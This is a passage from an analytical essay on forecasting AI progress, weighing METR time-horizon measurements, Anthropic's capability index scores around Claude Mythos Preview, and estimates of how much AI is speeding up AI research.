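But Cotra's argument drew on the tasks as well as the chart, and Cotra wrote that the 12-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally. The model could already solve most of the tasks longer than eight hours at least sometimes, so Cotra thought its successors were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, and ported a large game to a new platform. These jobs would take people weeks or months, although they came with unusually precise specifications and the results were imperfect.

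That argument is a strong reason to abandon the 24-hour figure, because even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 35 hours by the end of December. It is a weaker reason to choose 100 hours, because none of this evidence measures how fast the horizon is growing.

Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would keep its meaning at such lengths. A month-long software project breaks naturally into pieces, unlike the job of debugging one failing test, which several people can't usefully share. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work fully, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague at METR had proposed measuring difficulty by the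 calendar time a large team would need, which might be only a few weeks for a task that takes one person a year.

### What the 80% horizon adds

The 80% horizon looks like a useful check on a score such as Opus 4.6's because it falls at shorter task lengths, where METR has many more tasks. It also showed slower progress in 2025, rising by 25% from o3 to GPT-5 while the 50% horizon rose by 49%.

The 80% horizon isn't an independent check, however, because the same two parameters of METR's fitted curve determine both horizons. As METR explained in its January note, a model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope (β) of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour. If its successor does equally well on short tasks and better on the longest ones, the fitted curve is flatter, with a 50% horizon of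 six hours and a β of 0.7. The successor's 80% horizon then falls to 50 minutes, even though it is no worse at tasks of any length.

METR described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and said that a more flexible curve would be better. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concluded that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. METR still expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar over the long run. The slopes can be similar even if the 80% levels are badly wrong. For a single surprising model, a forecaster learns more from the raw success rate on tasks of one to four hours than from the fitted 50% or 80% horizon.

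### METR's November 2026 update

Claude Mythos Preview was the last model on METR's old time-horizon chart, in May. Kinniment and colleagues published the replacement on 20 November, and it shows a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes some tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended.

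The best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example, citing The Information. Doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would reach 40 hours in August 2026, so the February score and the November update are reasonably consistent, even though they come from different tasks.

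The update counted against Greenblatt's 170-day forecast, which implied a one-week time horizon in about July 2027. Cotra's revision fared much better. The 3.5-month doubling time behind the 100-hour guess is almost exactly what METR found eight months later, although "about a working week" is still well short of 100 hours.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with METR's January estimates for models since 2024 of 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. This suggests that the faster pace hinted at by a handful of models in early 2025 was real and had lasted, but it is no sign of a further speed-up during 2026. By November, there was good reason to abandon the seven-month line if it was still in use in February 2026, but little reason to revise a four-month line.

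METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, and the results were weaker. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

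The weak results fit the earlier concern that the faster rate may not apply to work that is harder to check, but one round of results can't show how fast models are improving at such work.

### Firm slopes and loose levels

In November, ErnestScribbler found limits of under 10% for doubling times and a factor of 2.3 for time horizons. Within those limits, a doubling time of 3.6 months could be anything from about 3.2 to 4 months, while a 12-hour time horizon could be 5 to 28 hours.

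The reanalysis also counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. People who would have taken longest are more likely to give up or fail, so averaging only the successes makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failures raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. This roughly cancels METR's estimated 30% reduction for noise in the human times, but applying only one of the two corrections would shift a forecaster's estimate up or down by about half a doubling. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times also widened the models' intervals by 14%, a small change since they already spanned a factor of ten.

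### Naam's objection

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the trend gives a badly misleading picture of real work. OpenAI and Google had published figures on how their own staff use AI, including an 80% time horizon for internal tasks. The models they used had no METR scores, so Naam estimated them from the ECI. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also compared the companies' figures, which work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model as of 1 September.

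Converting ECI scores into time horizons is imprecise, but that can't explain a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings. At roughly five ECI points per doubling, the index would have to be wrong by about 25 points, about as much as it rose from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2.

The kind of work is a better explanation. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR says that models do worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people judge the whole result, and that time horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

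Naam is probably right that a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do 12 hours of an employee's ordinary work. But if the gap between the charted horizon and the horizon for real work stays at five doublings, both double at the same rate. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be about 18 months behind the chart.

More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, the trend on METR's tasks would be a poor guide even to the rate of progress in real work.

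Four months is a short period, though, and an 80% horizon is fragile when measured on real work. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. Suppose some share of requests can't succeed whatever their length, perhaps because the files are missing or the question has no answer. With a β of 1, a 15% share makes the 80% horizon four times shorter, and a 19% share makes it 20 times shorter. At 20%, no task is short enough to have an 80% success rate.

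A fixed share of impossible requests would lower the measured time horizon but not its growth rate, so it can't by itself explain why the gap widened, though a slightly rising share could. If staff asked better models for more ambitious things, and the impossible share rose from 15% to 17% while the models' underlying time horizon doubled, the measured 80% horizon would rise by only 20%. The same change in requests would leave the measured 50% horizon just 6% lower than it would otherwise be. A year of 50% horizons from inside the companies, measured on a fixed mix of tasks, would test Naam's claim much better than four months of 80% horizons.

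## Claude Mythos Preview: one surprising result and the seven months after it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of its skill at hacking. On the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI, it scored about 161, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Anthropic's scores had been rising by 15 or 16 points a year, and at that rate the gain would have taken about six months.

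In November, METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025. Most of the evidence that outsiders got between April and July had suggested that no regime change had occurred, although in hindsight the April score can look like the first sign of one.

### One score and two growth ratios

Anthropic fitted a bent line to its scores twice. With the bend at the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

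A rough calculation shows why the two ratios differ so much. If Opus 4.6 was on the old line, that line had reached 155.6 by 7 April, and Mythos Preview was 5.4 points above it. If the line bends at Opus 4.6, it must gain those 5.4 points in 61 days, which takes an extra 32 points a year. If it bends at Opus 4.5, the gain is spread over 134 days, and the line must also pass close to Opus 4.6, which lowers its slope. The least-squares fit then adds only 11 points a year. The ratios of new slope to old are 3.1 and 1.7. Anthropic's figures are further apart, probably because these scores are rough readings from a chart and the company fitted more models.

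The ratio rises without limit as the assumed bend moves later. A bend one month before the announcement would have given about 5. A level shift of 5.4 points, with no change in the rate, fits the same score. The 4.28 therefore reflects the analyst's choice of bend date more than Anthropic's pace.

Anthropic called the result a slope change but said it did not know whether the trend would continue with future models. It also said it had interviewed the people responsible for the advances and was confident that the gains it had identified came from human research, not help from AI, though it could not publish the details.

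### The same model on the public index

Epoch AI had not scored Mythos Preview when Todd reviewed the evidence in the spring. An outside analyst had converted the AECI scores to the public scale, which put the model at about 161, close to the trend for the whole field. Todd had heard that this estimate was slightly too high because of a mistake in how Anthropic anchored its index.

Todd at first wondered which of the two indices to trust. A commenter pointed out that both charts used the same data from Anthropic, and that the conversion only made it possible to compare the model with OpenAI's and Google's.

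The two results are consistent. Mythos Preview was a large surprise for anyone forecasting Anthropic's scores but a small one for anyone forecasting the highest score from any developer, because Anthropic's models had been about 3.4 points below OpenAI's line on the public index. A model 5.4 points above Anthropic's line would be only about two points above OpenAI's. Epoch AI's later trend line, extended back to 7 April, gives about 159, which also leaves a lead of two points, or less than two months of progress.

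### Todd's four explanations

Todd set out four explanations for the jump. The last column of the table gives the result each would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | Evidence at the time | What later models should do |
|---|---|---|
| A fluke, or Anthropic catching up | One model, from a developer that had been behind | Return to the old line, or keep pace with other developers |
| An unusually large training run | A price about five times as high | Keep the lead only if later runs are as large |
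| General skill at long tasks | Results on coding and other agentic work | Pull further ahead on such tasks |
| Research sped up by AI | Staff reports of much higher productivity | Pull further ahead on most measures |

Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. The price suggested the model might be five times larger than its predecessors. By the earlier accounting, using five times the usual compute adds about 6.6 ECI points, enough to explain the whole surprise. But price is poor evidence of training compute, because it also reflects demand and the cost of running the model. Kaplan's compute disclosure doesn't settle the question.

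The third explanation assumes that an AI which learns to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One reader had abandoned this view. A junior developer who can finish a two-week feature alone is not necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a project with a million lines of code.

The productivity gains from AI seemed too small to support the fourth explanation. Anthropic's staff had reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, up from a median of two for Opus 4.6. Ryan Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would be as happy with its current AI help as with no AI help and technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought this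 very unlikely, and Todd reports his estimate as about 1.6. Research also needs compute for experiments, so Todd reckoned that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would speed up AI progress only about 1.2-fold, well short of the threefold speed-up needed to explain the jump.

Todd then named five things to watch over the next three months:

- METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos Preview, which should be about six hours if the jump was real
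- whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend
- whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing faster than OpenAI's
- better estimates of how much AI was helping researchers
- the price of renting chips, which had risen 30% in four months after falling by about 30% a year

Revenue and chip prices depend on demand for AI as well as on the speed of research, so they are weaker tests of the four explanations.

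### What outsiders learned from April to August

The first relevant result, Claude Opus 4.7's AECI score, came before Todd wrote. Anthropic announced the model nine days after Mythos Preview, and its score was back on the earlier trend line.

The changepoint method described earlier shows how much this mattered. Suppose the scores of Anthropic's models usually scatter by two points around the line, and a typical change in the rate is about as large as the old rate. Suppose also that the probability of a change was 1 in 20 at each of the two models before Mythos Preview, or about 10% in all. Mythos Preview's score then gives a Bayes factor of 8.5 in favour of a new rate, which raises the probability of a change from 10% to nearly 50%. Adding Opus 4.7's score cuts the combined Bayes factor to 1.2 and the probability to about 12%. Allowing for an outlier would lower both figures.

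This calculation treats the two models as members of one series. But Mythos was a new and larger class of model, so Opus 4.7 could be on the old trend line for its class while Mythos began a higher one, which would be a level shift. The result was mainly evidence against faster progress across all the models Anthropic was building, but only limited evidence, because models announced nine days apart must have been developed at the same time. Any help Mythos Preview gave researchers would have come too late for most of the work on Opus 4.7.

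METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May. The model's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have reached about 17 hours by April. Todd had inferred about 40 hours from the AECI. Both figures are inside the interval, so the measurement could not distinguish the old rate from a much faster one. Todd had chosen the 80% horizon because it would still be within the measurable range, but METR derives it from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon.

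The next releases also showed no sign of faster growth. Claude Fable 5 set a public ECI record in June but scored within about a point of the trend, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's main July releases were about two points below it. At the end of Todd's three months, a forecaster using public scores had good reason to treat Mythos Preview as a fluke or a one-time jump.

Estimates of AI's help to researchers were less reassuring, though also less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have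 made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR later calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

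### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

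METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is the AECI, and the estimate depends on how the analyst treats it:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
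| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval is well above 1, which would be strong evidence of a change if nobody had chosen the date or the models after seeing the scores. The range across other choices better shows how much the result could depend on them, and its lower end is close to 1, which would mean no change.

METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so the comparison would understate Anthropic's progress. METR also warned that the benchmarks were increasingly saturated and that the link between these scores and broader real-world ability was uncertain.

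According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. More importantly, they helped rule out the explanation that progress took a single step at Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue for this using public models alone, but the later unreleased models were too far above the old trend line to fit it.

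METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

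The public can see the AECI chart and dispute the rate, but it has almost no basis for assessing the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it. Outsiders therefore have stronger grounds for believing that Anthropic sped up than that AI caused the speedup.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

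### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI doubles the overall rate of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) worked through this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, but had not seen the unredacted assessment.

The first step splits progress into algorithms and training compute, as in the accounting described earlier. The growth of compute has not sped up, so better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If algorithms normally supply a share a of progress, and AI multiplies the overall rate by r, then the rate of algorithmic progress must rise by a factor of

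1 + (r − 1)/a

Cotra estimated this at about 2.5 to 3 if the overall rate doubled, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour then has to rise 4- to 9-fold, which is the square of the first factor.

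Cotra's last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. After several months, the required uplift might be about tenfold. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, which would help far more than hiring nine more people per researcher.

The next table repeats the first two steps with different inputs. With the earlier estimates of compute and efficiency, the algorithms' share comes to 53%, or 80% if the compute behind Claude models grew only twofold a year.

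| Overall speed-up due to AI | Labour uplift if a = 53% | Labour uplift if a = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff were reporting informally by then. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm either figure very strongly, because the reports share the weaknesses of earlier surveys and the calculated figure depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. In April, Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it observed. This implies a much smaller role for labour than Cotra assumed. On that estimate, a twelvefold uplift would speed up overall progress only about 1.6-fold.

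For Mythos Preview, the same arithmetic with Cotra's square root turns Greenblatt's 1.6-fold uplift into an overall speed-up of 1.14 to 1.21, in line with Todd's figure. The fourfold uplift that staff reported gives 1.5 to 1.8. So the fourth explanation looked weak in April largely because Todd and Greenblatt distrusted the survey, with good reason. If the staff were right, AI was already speeding up progress substantially.

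### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of their scenario. The model forecasts they had published less than three months earlier gave a speed-up that large by November a probability below 4%, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them.

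They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. They called METR's assessment the biggest single source of the change.

A forecaster who starts at 4% needs a Bayes factor of 24 to reach even odds. METR's access and unpublished evidence might justify a factor that large. The published scores alone probably don't, because the result they give depends so much on which models are included. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.4, AI is speeding up progress about 1.3-fold. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so that speedup would be little surprise.

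In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is a risky way to use a surprising result, because the remaining histories are the model's most explosive ones and stay explosive afterwards. If the measured speed-up is too high, or the model is wrong in some other way, the forecast will be wrong too. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also looked for the reason the model had failed, but reached no strong conclusion.

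Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised. Six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Anyone who had accepted that figure needed to revise their views less in November.

### A late reasoning boost, or a jump and a smaller change

The most interesting objection came from nostalgebraist, who argued after METR's assessment that the field's speed-up in 2024 was really OpenAI's (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024). Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Perhaps each company sped up once, for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic got there a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with the change in 2024, because they weren't good enough then.

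This explanation fits part of METR's account, since METR also thought other factors had contributed in late 2025, but it fits the earlier scores less well. Before the change, Anthropic was gaining about 15 points a year on the AECI. On the public index, OpenAI and others gained about 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, while the best score by any non-reasoning model had risen by only about 6 a year. The two indexes use different scales, but the difference isn't obviously large enough to account for the gap between 15 and 6. Anthropic therefore seems to have had at least part of the benefit of reasoning before October 2025, so a delayed boost would explain less of the change.

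Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that anyone who doubts that AI labour drove the speed-up should conclude that a given amount of research effort now yields more progress than expected. That too would make later progress faster than people had thought.

A second objection is that the trend did change, but by less than METR's chart shows. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Opus 5.5 to redraw the chart with different trend lines. In METR's version, the AECI rises by about 29 points a year after October 2025. A line that jumps at Mythos Preview and then climbs at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the scores quite well. If the faster rate starts ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to use the new model, it is 1.69 times the old rate.

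dprkay found it hard to do without a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. If better algorithms explained the lead, Anthropic must have trained Opus 4.7 with unusually little compute to cancel them out. METR's finding about compute doesn't exclude a jump either. It rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but one larger class of model can raise the level without changing how fast compute grows.

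With the Mythos models removed, the remaining line climbs by almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line. That can't last, or the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that the later Opus models were partly catching up by learning from Mythos. dprkay's preferred interpretation is a speed-up factor of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently, but dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

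Other evidence from the autumn is mixed. Google DeepMind reported steady growth on its own index in October, so the change may not extend to every leading developer. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are a reason to doubt that faster growth on well-specified tasks carries over to ordinary work. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public ECI in November, 11.5 points more than Fable 5 had scored five months earlier. That is about 28 points a year, almost exactly the rate on METR's chart, and Anthropic doesn't run the ECI. However, this is only one model, and METR may already have counted an early version of it among the unreleased models.

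### Whether the April score was the first sign

Anthropic's April estimate with the bend at Opus 4.5 was 28.8 points a year, close to the rate of about 29 in METR's chart seven months later. The estimate with the later bend, 67.4 points a year, was too high by more than a factor of two. Extending each rate from 161 in April gives about 170 by the end of October at the old rate, about 177 at 28.8 points a year, and about 199 at 67.4.

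The match is less impressive than it looks because both fits use a line that can bend but not jump, so any jump at Mythos Preview appears as a steeper slope. If dprkay's version is right, most of the model's lead in April was a one-time jump, and the new rate became visible only with later models.

The score was therefore consistent with a regime change but weak evidence for one. A forecaster would have been right to raise the probability of a new rate to nearly a half on 7 April and to lower it to about 12% when Opus 4.7 appeared, even though the rate had probably changed by then. A later run of high scores, several of them from models that outsiders could not see, strengthened the case for a regime change.

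The April score is even weaker evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic attributed the gains behind Mythos Preview to human research, and METR's 80% refers to the speed-up in the autumn. If both are right, human research first sped up Anthropic's progress and AI later kept it fast. No measurement of Mythos Preview in April could have revealed AI's later role.
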